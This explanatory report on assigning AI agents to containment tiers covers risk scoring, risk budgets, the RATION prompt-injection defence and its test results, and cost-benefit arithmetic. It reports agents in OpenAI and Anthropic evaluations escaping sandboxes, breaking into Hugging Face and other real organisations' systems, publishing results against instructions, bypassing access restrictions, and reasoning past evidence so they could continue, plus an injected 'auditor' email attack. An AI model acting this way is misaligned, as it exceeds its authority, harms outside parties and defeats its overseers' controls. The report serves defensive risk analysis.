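Suppose a company rates likelihood as 1 below 10%, 2 from 10% to 50%, and 3 above that. It rates damage as 1 below £10,000, 2 up to £1 million, and 3 above that, then multiplies the two ratings to get a score. A task with a 9% chance of losing £2 million scores 1 × 3 = 3, and a task with a 12% chance of losing £20,000 scores 2 × 2 = 4. The second task scores higher, but its expected loss is £2,400, compared with £180,000 for the first.

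Cox found that risk matrices do worst when frequent failures tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Decisions based on a matrix can then be worse than random ones. Agents' failures often follow this pattern. For example, the document summariser fails often but does little harm, while the migration rarely fails but causes severe damage when it does.

WHO's table for laboratories is also a risk matrix. It assigns a level directly to each combination of likelihood and consequences, so it avoids the false multiplication, but it still groups very different risks together. It does at least make people consider the two separately, and a laboratory without good data has few better options. Landwehr and Lubbes defended their own ratings similarly, saying that a coarse scheme was preferable to omitting important factors that nobody could measure precisely.

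### Sums, products and worst factors

Three imaginary tasks, each rated from 1 to 3 on three factors, show how much the choice of rule matters.

| Ratings | Sum | Product | Worst factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 27 | 3 |

Adding or multiplying the risk factors can rank a task that is moderately risky in every way above one with a single serious danger. Scoring each task by its worst factor reverses that order, but it gives the same score to a task with one serious danger and a task with three.

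Landwehr and Lubbes say that adding the factor scores is reasonable if each step on every scale represents a roughly equal change in risk and the factors are roughly independent. Where their own factors weren't independent, they corrected the total by hand. For example, if an interactive terminal with fixed functions had a connection that could only receive data, they treated it as no riskier than a receive-only terminal.

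The first condition is easiest to meet if each step represents a tenfold change, because adding steps is then equivalent to multiplying the real quantities. The migration is 100 times less likely to fail than the summariser, which is two steps down, but its failure costs 50,000 times as much, which is nearly five steps up. The migration therefore ends up almost three steps higher, which matches the expected losses of £1,000 for the migration and £2 for the summariser. The DoD Computer Security Center made a similar adjustment in 1985, when it put two points instead of one between Secret and Top Secret data because losing Top Secret data does far more damage.

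Multiplying the factors' scores makes sense when harm requires all of the factors. An agent can leak private data only if it can both read the data and send it out, so removing either ability prevents the leak. The product reflects this only if each factor's scale starts at zero. On a scale that starts at 1, an agent with no way to send data out still gets a positive score, which rises with the sensitivity of the data.

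The worst-factor rule suits dangers that are serious by themselves. If an agent can irreversibly change a company's only copy of its records, it doesn't matter that the agent has no memory and controls no other agents.

Most real tasks involve both sorts of danger, so no single rule is right for all the factors. It is better to follow CNSS and keep the ratings separate, using each one to choose the measures that address that factor. The sensitivity of the data would determine the agent's credentials and network access, reversibility would determine the backups and rehearsals, and the model's hacking ability would determine the strength of the barrier around the host. The worst rating could then determine how senior the person approving the task must be. An operator with thousands of tasks may still want a single number to sort them, but shouldn't use it to choose the sandbox.

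All of these schemes also score a task before it starts. The next section covers risk budgets, which instead change as the agent works.

### Do the tiers predict harm?

None of the documents that define these schemes offers evidence that tasks in the riskier tiers actually cause more harm. The 1985 classes came from an analysis of the Defense Department's policies and procedures. FIPS 199 defines its levels by the harm officials expect. Syed and colleagues say their severity ratings for particular failures are their own illustrations, not validated scores, and their four tiers also rest on judgement.

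Narayanan and Nagaraj run a simulation with 17 imaginary bank agents. When one agent fails its tests, the system blocks the six others that depend on it, directly or indirectly, and leaves the remaining ten running. This shows that their method for tracing failures between agents works as designed, but it doesn't test whether the risk scores are right, because the researchers chose the ratings themselves.

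They also chose the weights, and the tiers are sensitive to them. If the weights were 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, and the cut-offs stayed at the same percentages of the maximum, the migration would move from Tier 2 to Tier 1. Narayanan and Nagaraj say that a real bank should use its own data to set the limit on tool risk. It should set the weights the same way.

Liu and colleagues' seven profiles are typical cases, not assessments of real systems. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different people may interpret the rubric differently and get different results. An organisation could check this with little effort by asking two people to score the same 50 tasks independently. If they often disagree about the tier, a score of 28.2 is far less precise than it looks.

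Checking whether the tiers predict harm would be harder, because good containment prevents some of the harm being measured. If the riskiest tasks run in the strongest sandboxes, they may cause less harm than the others, which could make accurate scores look wrong. Operators should therefore count attempts as well as damage, including the requests a sandbox blocked, the mistakes a reviewer caught and the times someone had to restore a backup.

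Rare disasters would still be hard to rate. A company would need about 3,000 migrations in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below one in 1,000. Few companies will run that many, so the rating that matters most for the most dangerous jobs will remain a matter of judgement. Companies could learn faster by pooling their records of failures and near misses, but they would first have to score their tasks in the same way.

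## Should the tier change while the agent is working?

An operator who scores a task before it starts has to guess how the agent will do it. The user usually gives only a goal, and the agent chooses its steps as it learns more. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent writing a report from a company's records. It could analyse the records on the company's own computers or send them to an outside service. The report might be equally good either way, but the second method gives the records to another company.

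### How a risk estimate goes stale

The risk can rise because of something the agent finds. A summariser becomes more dangerous when it opens a document that contains a prompt injection. A bug-fixing agent may come across a working password in the code, which gives it access nobody considered when scoring the task. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, said of the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI had mistakenly relied on a judgement of the model's intent from the start of the test (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). Like Liu and colleagues, he wants a reassessment whenever an agent's capabilities change, and he thinks it should include whether to continue the task.

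Steps that the agent has permission to take can also add up to harm. *RATION* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to restart a company's service. If a malicious log entry leads it to keep doing so, the service stays down even though each restart is within the rules. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who authorises the purchase of one item. The agent passes the job to two other agents, each with permission to buy one, and the user ends up with two. To prevent this, the agents need a shared count, and each has to reserve the item before buying it.

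OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes similar problems with a model built to work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. Many safeguards check one action at a time, but OpenAI found that steps that each looked acceptable could add up to an outcome that nobody would have approved.

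In one internal test, OpenAI told a model to share its results only on Slack and relied on the sandbox to block outside access. The model published them on a public website. OpenAI quickly withdrew them, but other people had already seen the method and later used it.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model and added a monitor that follows its whole series of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue after a false alarm. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. OpenAI then restored limited access. The replay is weak evidence about failures OpenAI hasn't seen, because the company designed the safeguards in response to incidents like the ones it replayed.

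### Risk budgets since 2004

The idea of limiting total risk comes from a 2004 report on military secrets by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. According to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), the group found that some military users were avoiding the classification system because it was so restrictive. For example, they treated drone images from Iraq as unclassified and protected them with improvised rules.

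JASON proposed that the government first decide how many secrets it could tolerate losing each year. The number had to be above zero, because every operation carries some risk. Officials would then share more information until they reached that limit. JASON's example of a unit of risk was the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance read one document on a screen for one day.

*Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2007) turned this into a more detailed design at IBM. The system scores each access by multiplying the likelihood of damage by its size, then compares the score with two boundaries. It allows access below the soft boundary and refuses access above the hard one. In between, it allows access with precautions such as extra auditing or a sandbox, and can deduct the amount above the soft boundary from the user's "line of risk credit."

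Suppose the soft boundary is 10, the hard boundary is 50 and a user has 20 units of credit. An access with a risk of 18 uses 8 units, so the user can make two of them but not a third. An access with a risk of 9 uses no credit, however often the user repeats it. This may be tolerable for a person, who can open only so many files in a day, but an agent could make thousands of these accesses. A risk budget for agents should therefore deduct credit for small risks too.

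A follow-up paper, *Trading in Risk* (Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi, 2007), suggests letting employees buy and sell units of risk. It argues that a fixed supply of units limits the total damage even if the individual estimates are inaccurate. This is only partly right, because if the company underestimates every risk by half, the expected damage can reach twice the intended limit. Still, the older security systems used for comparison in the paper did not account for total risk.

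*Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, a proposal for the US military, would also have let circumstances change the decision. A cyberattack could make the rules stricter, and troops under heavy fire might get information they normally couldn't see. The proposal was intended for 2016 or later, and most of the reliable data it needed on people, computers and threats didn't exist. Gregory and Loscocco, who worked at the US National Security Agency, add in *Using the Flask Security Architecture to Facilitate Risk Adaptable Access Controls* that the systems in common use couldn't reliably support it.

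Risk budgets never became common. *RATION* suggests that ordinary permissions worked well enough for people, who act slowly, mostly mean well and fear punishment. Agents act much faster, and punishment doesn't deter them.

### How RATION works

Researchers at the AI company Perplexity and two American universities published *RATION* in October 2026, along with a working system of the same name. The system is mainly a defence against prompt injection. It tightens or relaxes control over an agent's tool calls but doesn't move the agent to a different sandbox. An operator could combine this control with any isolation tier.

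Before anyone uses the system, a language model sorts past requests into categories. For a telecoms company, these include answering questions about a public forum, reviewing accounts and notifying customers. Each category gets a list of the tools agents used in past runs without an attack, and three thresholds: one for all tool calls, one for calls that change data or contact an outside party, and one for the amount of text the model processes. RATION keeps these counts separate, whereas the scoring formulas in the previous section combine different risks into one number.

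Each threshold is the 95th percentile of the counts from past runs. With 100 runs, this is the 95th lowest count, so up to five ordinary runs would have exceeded it. With fewer than 20 runs, it is the highest count, so one unusually long run can set the threshold.

When a new request arrives, a language model categorizes it and extracts any explicit limits. If the user writes "Email the report to Alice, using at most two messages", the agent may send email only to Alice, and at most two messages. RATION doesn't add limits that the user didn't state.

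An ordinary program then checks every tool call before it runs. If the call breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool that isn't on the list, the program blocks it and reports the broken rule to the agent. If the call would exceed a threshold, the program holds it and prompts the agent to reread the user's request. The agent can then drop the action or propose it again.

In the researchers' main example, a user asks an agent to process a request for a price quote and send an acknowledgement to a particular address. The quote contains a prompt injection with instructions to email the quote to an outside "auditor" and add the auditor to the company's system. RATION blocks the email because the user named a different recipient. The recipient check doesn't cover adding the auditor to the system, but the attack raises the number of calls that change data or contact outsiders above RATION's threshold.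 RATION then prompts the agent to reconsider, and the agent drops the injected task and finishes the user's.

The recipient limit would stop the email no matter how few actions the agent had taken, but the threshold catches the other actions only because there are too many of them. A shorter attack might have stayed below the threshold.

### What the tests found

The researchers tested RATION on four sets of simulated tasks and compared it with 13 other defences. They set the thresholds for each fifth of the tasks using runs from the other four fifths, so that no task influenced its own thresholds. The hardest set, DTap, covers 14 fields of work and uses prompt injections written by an automated attacker. The table gives the results without and with RATION.

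| Test set | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | GPT-5.4 | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | GPT-4.1 | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4.1 | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | GPT-4.1 | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

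RATION kept the agents useful, unlike many of the other defences. One defence that strictly limited the available tools cut successful attacks on DTap to 11.2%, but agents under attack completed only 27.3% of their tasks. RATION's five-point fall on AgentDyn is well within the margin of error.

DTap is the best guide to newer models. The researchers used the older GPT-4.1 on the other sets partly because the attacks in AgentDyn and AgentDojo almost never succeeded against GPT-5.4, even without a defence. Results on DTap varied greatly by type of work. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 40.6% to 4.0% in customer service but only from 48.5% to 39.4% in medicine.

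Most of the improvement came from explicit limits. On DTap's telecoms tasks, these limits reduced successful attacks from 42.3% to 14.7%, and the list of tools reduced them to 6.4%. Adding the three thresholds made no further difference. On AgentDyn, limits on totals that users had stated lowered the rate from 22.4% to 9.1%, while the thresholds lowered it from 5.9% to 1.4%. Counting actions therefore helps, but it seems to help most when the user has said how many are reasonable.

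The case for the thresholds is stronger when there is no attacker. In 12 tasks, the researchers made sure that a web page the agent needed was unavailable. Without a defence, agents did something unsafe in ten of the 12 runs, usually by searching places the user hadn't asked them to look. With RATION, none did. This is encouraging, but with so few runs, the true failure rate with RATION could still be as high as about 22%.

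The success rate of attackers who knew how RATION worked reached 15.7% on the telecoms tasks, compared with 6.4% for the standard attacks. RATION assumes that the descriptions of the agent's tools are trustworthy, and all the successes from the two strongest kinds of attack depended on that assumption. In one case, the agent looked up the right bill, for $75.89, but told the customer it was $80. RATION checks tool calls, not the agent's answers, so it didn't detect the wrong amount. Protecting the descriptions cut the success rate to 1.2%.

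### Unfamiliar and dangerous tasks

A request that fits no category gets every available tool and the highest threshold of any category, though any explicit limits still apply. The researchers want to avoid blocking legitimate work that they have no data about. An attacker can't easily trigger this treatment, because RATION chooses the category from the user's request before the agent reads anything else.

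But this gives the loosest general limits to the tasks that the operator understands least. US biosafety advice is to do the opposite and add safeguards until more data arrive. A company's first database migration would probably fit no category, so the agent would have every tool from the start. If the language model twice fails to name a valid category, RATION also skips the explicit limits. A safer default would be read-only tools in a strong isolation tier until someone has reviewed the task.

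RATION's second questionable choice is to raise a threshold by half each time it intervenes. Suppose an agent may make ten calls that change data. RATION holds the eleventh and raises the threshold to 15, so the call goes through if the agent proposes it again. After six interventions, the agent can make 113 such calls. The thresholds can make an agent reconsider, but they can't stop one that keeps trying, as OpenAI's long-running model often did.

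A fixed threshold would leave some ordinary tasks unfinished, because up to 5% of ordinary runs exceed each threshold by design. A company with 1,000 tasks a day could expect dozens of needless interruptions. The researchers designed the growing threshold for tests with no human present, and expect real products to ask the user instead. Users may approve out of habit, as Claude Code users did, but an operator could let the threshold grow once and require a person's decision after that. Otherwise the agent decides for itself whether it needs more room, much as it would with a self-request.

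Neither change would make the thresholds suitable for the most dangerous jobs, because they count actions rather than measure damage. Deleting a customer database and adding a meeting to a calendar each count as one call. The researchers encourage operators to add other limits, such as a cap on the number of records an agent may change. But if a single command could ruin the company, the operator has to choose the right tier before the agent starts.

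### Raising and lowering the tier

An operator can safely automate most decisions to raise a tier, since a false alarm usually only delays the work. The operator can often withdraw a password or block the network easily while the agent is working. Moving the agent from a container to a virtual machine is harder and usually means restarting it.

Raising the tier can't undo what has already happened. Zhou and Zhang explain that withdrawing access prevents the agent from reading more data but doesn't delete the copies it has made. It also doesn't cancel a request that another service has already accepted or recall a message that someone has received. If the agent ordered something and the connection then failed, the operator has to find out whether the order went through before allowing another attempt.

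How quickly an agent can be stopped matters for the same reason. OpenAI's *Control Room* may take 35 seconds to stop an agent, which could make 35 more tool calls in that time at one call a second. RATION avoids this delay by checking calls before they run. Stopping suddenly can also cause damage, such as when an agent is stopped mid-migration and leaves a company's records split between two databases. The operator of a migration should therefore decide in advance where the agent can safely pause.

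Lowering a tier during a task is riskier than starting in the lower one, because the agent keeps what it has already read. An agent might read confidential files in a sandbox with no network and then get internet access to look something up. Each tier could be reasonable alone, but together they let the agent send the files out. The agent may also have read a prompt injection that was harmless until the agent could act on it.

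Zhou and Zhang distinguish between making a choice within existing permissions and expanding them. If a user lets an agent send a report to a business partner, the agent can look up the partner's address in a trusted directory. If a document contains an instruction to copy in someone else, following it would require a new permission, which only an authorized person or system should grant. *RAdAC* would let urgent need outweigh risk, though another person might have to confirm the need. Agents need this check even more, since an attacker can easily write a document that makes a request look urgent.

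The safest way to lower a tier is to plan for it before the task starts. Zhou and Zhang suggest that an agent first explore with limited access, look for a plan that fits its existing permissions, and ask for more only if it can't find one. The migration agent could begin with read-only access to the old database and write a plan. After a person has checked the plan, a new session could receive the plan and temporary write access, but none of the material the first session read.

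## What does it cost to put a task in the wrong tier?

An operator can put a task in a tier that is too strict (over-containment) or too loose (under-containment), either at the start of the task or halfway through. Over-containment does a little harm nearly every time, by blocking downloads and making people wait. Under-containment usually does no harm, because most tasks go well in any sandbox, but occasionally it leads to a very large loss. Staff complain about over-containment every week, while a company may not notice that it has been under-containing its agents until one of them does serious damage. A simple calculation puts the two mistakes on the same scale.

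### When the strong tier is worth its price

Suppose an operator has a weak tier and a strong tier. Call a task "dangerous" if the agent will cause a serious loss unless the containment prevents it. The choice depends on five quantities:

- **p**, the chance that the task is dangerous
- **w**, the chance that the weak tier fails to prevent the loss
- **s**, the chance that the strong tier fails to prevent it
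- **L**, the size of the loss
- **c**, the extra cost of using the strong tier.

In the weak tier, the expected loss is p × w × L. In the strong tier it is p × s × L, and the operator also pays c. The strong tier is therefore cheaper on average when:

p × (w − s) × L > c

The left side is the expected loss that the stronger tier prevents, and the right side is the price of preventing it.

Suppose c is $20, L is $2 million, w is 0.10 and s is 0.01. Putting a dangerous task in the weak tier adds 0.09 × $2 million, or $180,000, to the expected loss, while putting a harmless task in the strong tier wastes $20. The first mistake costs as much as 9,000 of the second, so the strong tier is worth using whenever p is above 1 in 9,000, even if the operator is 99.9% sure that the task is harmless.

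These figures are illustrative, and deciding what to include in them is the hard part in practice. The extra cost should cover everything the operator gives up, including staff time and delays. If the strong tier makes the task impossible, c is the whole value of the task. The loss should include harm to outsiders, which is easy to leave out.

The rule gives sensible results for three of the four example jobs. The document summariser can do so little damage that almost any extra cost is too high. The agent in the hacking test has instructions to attack, so p is large. Even if p is only one in ten and the other figures are unchanged, the strong tier is worth up to $18,000 a run. The bug-fixer falls in between, and the result depends mostly on whether it can reach real passwords.

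For the database migration, a stronger barrier around the host barely helps, so w and s are almost equal and the left side of the rule is close to zero. The strong tier isn't worth even $20. The operator should instead spend the money on a backup that the agent can't access, which would reduce L.

### Sorting 100,000 jobs

A company that runs 100,000 agent jobs a year can't consider each one carefully, so it needs a policy for assigning them to tiers. Suppose that 100 of these jobs are dangerous and nobody knows which. The company could run every job in the weak tier, run every job in the strong tier, or use a classifier, a program that sorts jobs, and send only the flagged ones to the strong tier. The classifier in this example catches 83% of dangerous jobs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The next section explains where the 83% figure comes from.

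| Policy | Extra cost of the strong tier | Expected losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tier for every job | $0 | $20.0 million | $20.0 million |
| Strong tier for every job | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Sort with the classifier | $0.1 million | $5.1 million | $5.2 million |

Sorting adds more to the expected losses than it saves. It saves $1.9 million because only 5,078 jobs go to the strong tier. But 17 dangerous jobs run in the weak tier, and each adds $180,000 to the expected losses, or about $3.1 million altogether.

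The threshold of 1 in 9,000 leads to the same conclusion. Before sorting, 1 job in 1,000 is dangerous, compared with about 1 in 5,600 of the jobs the classifier clears. That is still above the threshold, so even the cleared jobs belong in the strong tier. Sorting becomes the cheapest policy only if the classifier catches more than about 89% of the dangerous jobs.

False alarms cost much less than misses. If the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of harmless jobs instead of 5%, the total cost would rise by about $100,000, which is less than the expected loss from missing one more dangerous job. The company should therefore accept more false alarms to catch more dangerous jobs. A classifier that caught 95% of dangerous jobs and wrongly flagged 30% of harmless ones would reduce the total cost to about $3.5 million, less than the cost of using the strong tier for everything.

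The best policy depends on the size of the loss and the price of the strong tier. The next table gives totals in millions of dollars, still using the original classifier.

| Loss (L) | Extra cost (c) | Weak for all | Strong for all | Sort | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $20 | 20.0 | 4.0 | 5.2 | Strong for all |
| $200,000 | $20 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 | Sort |
| $20 million | $20 | 200.0 | 22.0 | 50.7 | Strong for all |
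| $2 million | $2 | 20.0 | 2.2 | 5.1 | Strong for all |
| $2 million | $200 | 20.0 | 22.0 | 6.1 | Sort |

If c stays at $20, putting every task in the weak tier is cheapest when the loss L is below about $13,600. Sorting tasks between the tiers is cheapest from there to about $1.24 million, and putting every task in the strong tier is cheapest above that. If L stays at $2 million, sorting becomes cheaper than using the strong tier for everything once c exceeds about $32.

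Only the ratio of L to c affects which policy wins, so cutting the strong tier's cost, c, to a tenth has the same effect on the choice as making the loss, L, ten times larger. This favours METR's approach of running tasks at the strict level unless they can't work there. A job that needs no network loses almost nothing by running in a virtual machine that starts in a tenth of a second, so a company gains little by working out which of those jobs could do without one. Sorting is more useful for jobs that would lose something important in the strong tier.

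Even if every job runs in the strong tier, half of the $4.0 million cost comes from cases in which that tier fails. Reporting by Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* suggests that operators shouldn't set s at zero. Kahn writes that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the break-in at Hugging Face proved insufficient, and that the company stopped training again in September. If s were 0.05 instead of 0.01, using the strong tier for every job would cost $12 million, mostly from losses that the tier was meant to prevent.

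### How OpenAI ranked its own workloads

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began in an evaluation that OpenAI had not counted among its riskiest workloads. OpenAI considered the riskiest to be internal use of its frontier models and the reinforcement learning runs that train them, both of which can combine an advanced model with tools, sensitive systems and network access. It concentrated its monitoring on those workloads and did not monitor all the other runs in which a model used tools.

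The evaluation was ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which a model has to find and exploit flaws in practice software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on these evaluations. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI also left out the classifiers, instructions and reviewing programs that restrain its models when customers use them.

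Leaving out those safeguards is reasonable if the sandbox is certain to hold, and OpenAI had tested and validated it. The company assumed that the agents would stay off the internet and that agents on different tasks would work separately. According to OpenAI's technical report, network rules were stricter for some workloads than others, because some research needed web pages or software packages. The rules balanced security and usefulness "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time."

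In the decision rule, L looked small because the practice targets were worthless, and w looked tiny because the sandbox had passed its tests. The value of p was unusually high, since the models had instructions to attack and few restraints, but multiplying it by a tiny w still gave a low risk estimate. The same circular reasoning lowered the hacking test's score under Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula. OpenAI judged that the work needed little monitoring because it expected the sandbox to hold, which left few other safeguards if the sandbox failed.

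OpenAI had several chances to correct the estimate. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. In early July, the agents' activity overwhelmed a shared internal service. Staff found that the service was seriously compromised, repaired it and let the cybersecurity evaluations resume on 7 July. The leaders who handled the repair didn't know how significant the earlier signs were.

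Staff treated each warning as a fault to fix or dismiss. Each warning was also evidence that w was much higher than OpenAI had assumed, and that the whole evaluation belonged in a stronger tier.

Agents reached the internet again on 8 July. From 11 to 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, looking for solutions to their exercises. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI's own security alert came three days later, and the company connected the two events on 20 July. Fortune reports that the agents also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI says its own customers were unaffected.

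The size of the loss is hard to establish. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences. This is weak evidence of the damage because it is an opening request from an injured party. But if L were $100 million and the example's other figures stayed the same, the strong tier would be worth $20 for any task with more than a 1 in 450,000 chance of being dangerous.

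OpenAI's investigation also found a warning sign that an assessor could have checked for in advance. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. These were 22% of the set but 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. Agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky approaches when the intended one failed. A task's risk estimate should therefore account for whether the task can be solved at all. Checking this usually takes little effort, and removing an impossible task lowers p without making the evaluation worse.

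### Was the ranking really to blame?

SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things* summarises a discussion among security specialists, one of whom, Ciaran Martin, described the incident differently, as a failure of testing and containment. In his view, the model did as it was told and shouldn't have been able to do so much. OpenAI emphasises bad luck, describing a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

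OpenAI's ranking determined how much protection remained after the sandbox failed, though Martin is right that a better sandbox would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In another test, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. By these estimates, safeguards that OpenAI already had would have made a large difference if it had applied them to the evaluation.

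The estimate about monitoring is probably optimistic because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. Moreover, the staff who received an alert in June let the run continue. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for alerts addresses that weakness more directly than a better detector would.

The claim that the circumstances were rare is also only partly reassuring. OpenAI ran these evaluations on a large scale, with hard tasks and models trained to persist, so a combination unlikely in any one run could still appear before long. Its agents escaped again in September during a different kind of work.

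### Seven runs at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude might have had internet access. In six runs, which made up three incidents, Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts the original search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs and four models.

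All seven runs were hacking exercises with fictional targets, built by the same outside company. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack. The machines were in fact online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company, and neither of them knew about the connection.

In one incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked that company in four runs. It gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, where it remained for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into the systems of an unrelated company, then stopped when it identified them as real. When Anthropic began notifying the three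 organisations from the first review, it could reach only two, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave similar explanations for why nobody had better protected these tests. Anthropic wrote that a test environment full of fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk" because nothing inside it is real. The 1985 index and FIPS 199 underrate the risk of hacking tests for the same reason.

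Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. In April, well before it discovered the incidents, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security. The effort covered the systems that hold model weights and customer data, its computing clusters and its internal agents, but it missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

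Two competitors therefore made similar mistakes at about the same time. Each gave priority to the places where it kept valuable things and paid less attention to an environment that held nothing of value except a capable agent with orders to attack. One case could be an oversight, but two suggest that people who estimate risk tend to focus on the value of what a sandbox contains and forget that it is also supposed to protect everyone outside it.

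Anthropic's review also provides a rare estimate of how often such failures happen. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. This rate corresponds to p × w in the decision rule, the chance that a task is dangerous and the weak tier fails. If each failure cost $2 million and stronger containment would have prevented nine-tenths of them, it would have been worth up to about $77 a run.

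That figure is rough. In four of the six runs, the agent attacked the same company in the same exercise, so it may be fairer to count three incidents, which halves the figure to about $38. Nobody has published the cost of the incidents. The review covered runs where internet access was possible, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of them were actually online. If that number was small, the failure rate among online runs was much higher than 1 in 23,500. Even so, checking the network settings before each batch would have cost far less than $38 a run.

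### Why the model's good behaviour was not enough

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values. Claude had been misinformed about its surroundings and had done what the exercise asked. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind, and it now attributes the behaviour partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

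Researchers found evidence for this by replaying parts of the incidents with changes. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was easier to deter, and went ahead much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

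Anthropic also simulated the Mythos 5 exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so the results may not carry over to the real world. But if an operator used 30% for p, the strong tier would be worth up to $54,000 a run with the illustrative figures. For this kind of test, model improvements haven't yet come close to making strong isolation unnecessary.

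A monitor can also repeat the model's mistake. Anthropic tested new monitors that review the model's written reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to the same wrong conclusion, that nothing was real. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught these behaviours. An operator who sets w assuming that a monitor backs up the sandbox should know which kind it is.

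Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. It now asks organisations that test its unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards to use a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and to verify this before every evaluation. They should also confirm that each exercise can be solved, name the permitted targets, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as statements that may be wrong. Most of these measures take a few minutes of preparation.

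### The October decision on live internet access

Sealing a sandbox by default does not cover tests in which an operator deliberately opens the network. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic notes that in this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

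Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes milder cases from the company's evaluations and everyday work. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effects and were much less severe than the four break-ins.

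Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The company has in effect put a whole class of work in a stronger tier instead of trying to sort the risky tests from the safe ones. That is sensible if it can't predict which tests will go wrong. It seems that it can't, because the break-ins came from routine exercises and its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour that severe.

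The decision makes the tests less realistic. Many agents work on the live web, and an evaluation on stored or simulated pages may not show how a model treats real forms and restrictions. Anthropic had itself called in July for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against risk. If a company learns less about a model before release, it may underestimate p afterwards, when the model has customers and live access, so some of the danger moves from testing to deployment. Good replicas of websites would reduce the problem, but the cost of building them belongs in c.

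### What stricter containment costs

Both companies have described what they gave up for stronger containment, but neither has published a total. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume.

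OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning was only part of the disruption. On 18 August, the company had still not moved a significant number of workloads involving Astra to more secure systems. It wrote that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." It moved safety research to the new systems first, which suggests that the pause had delayed safety research too.

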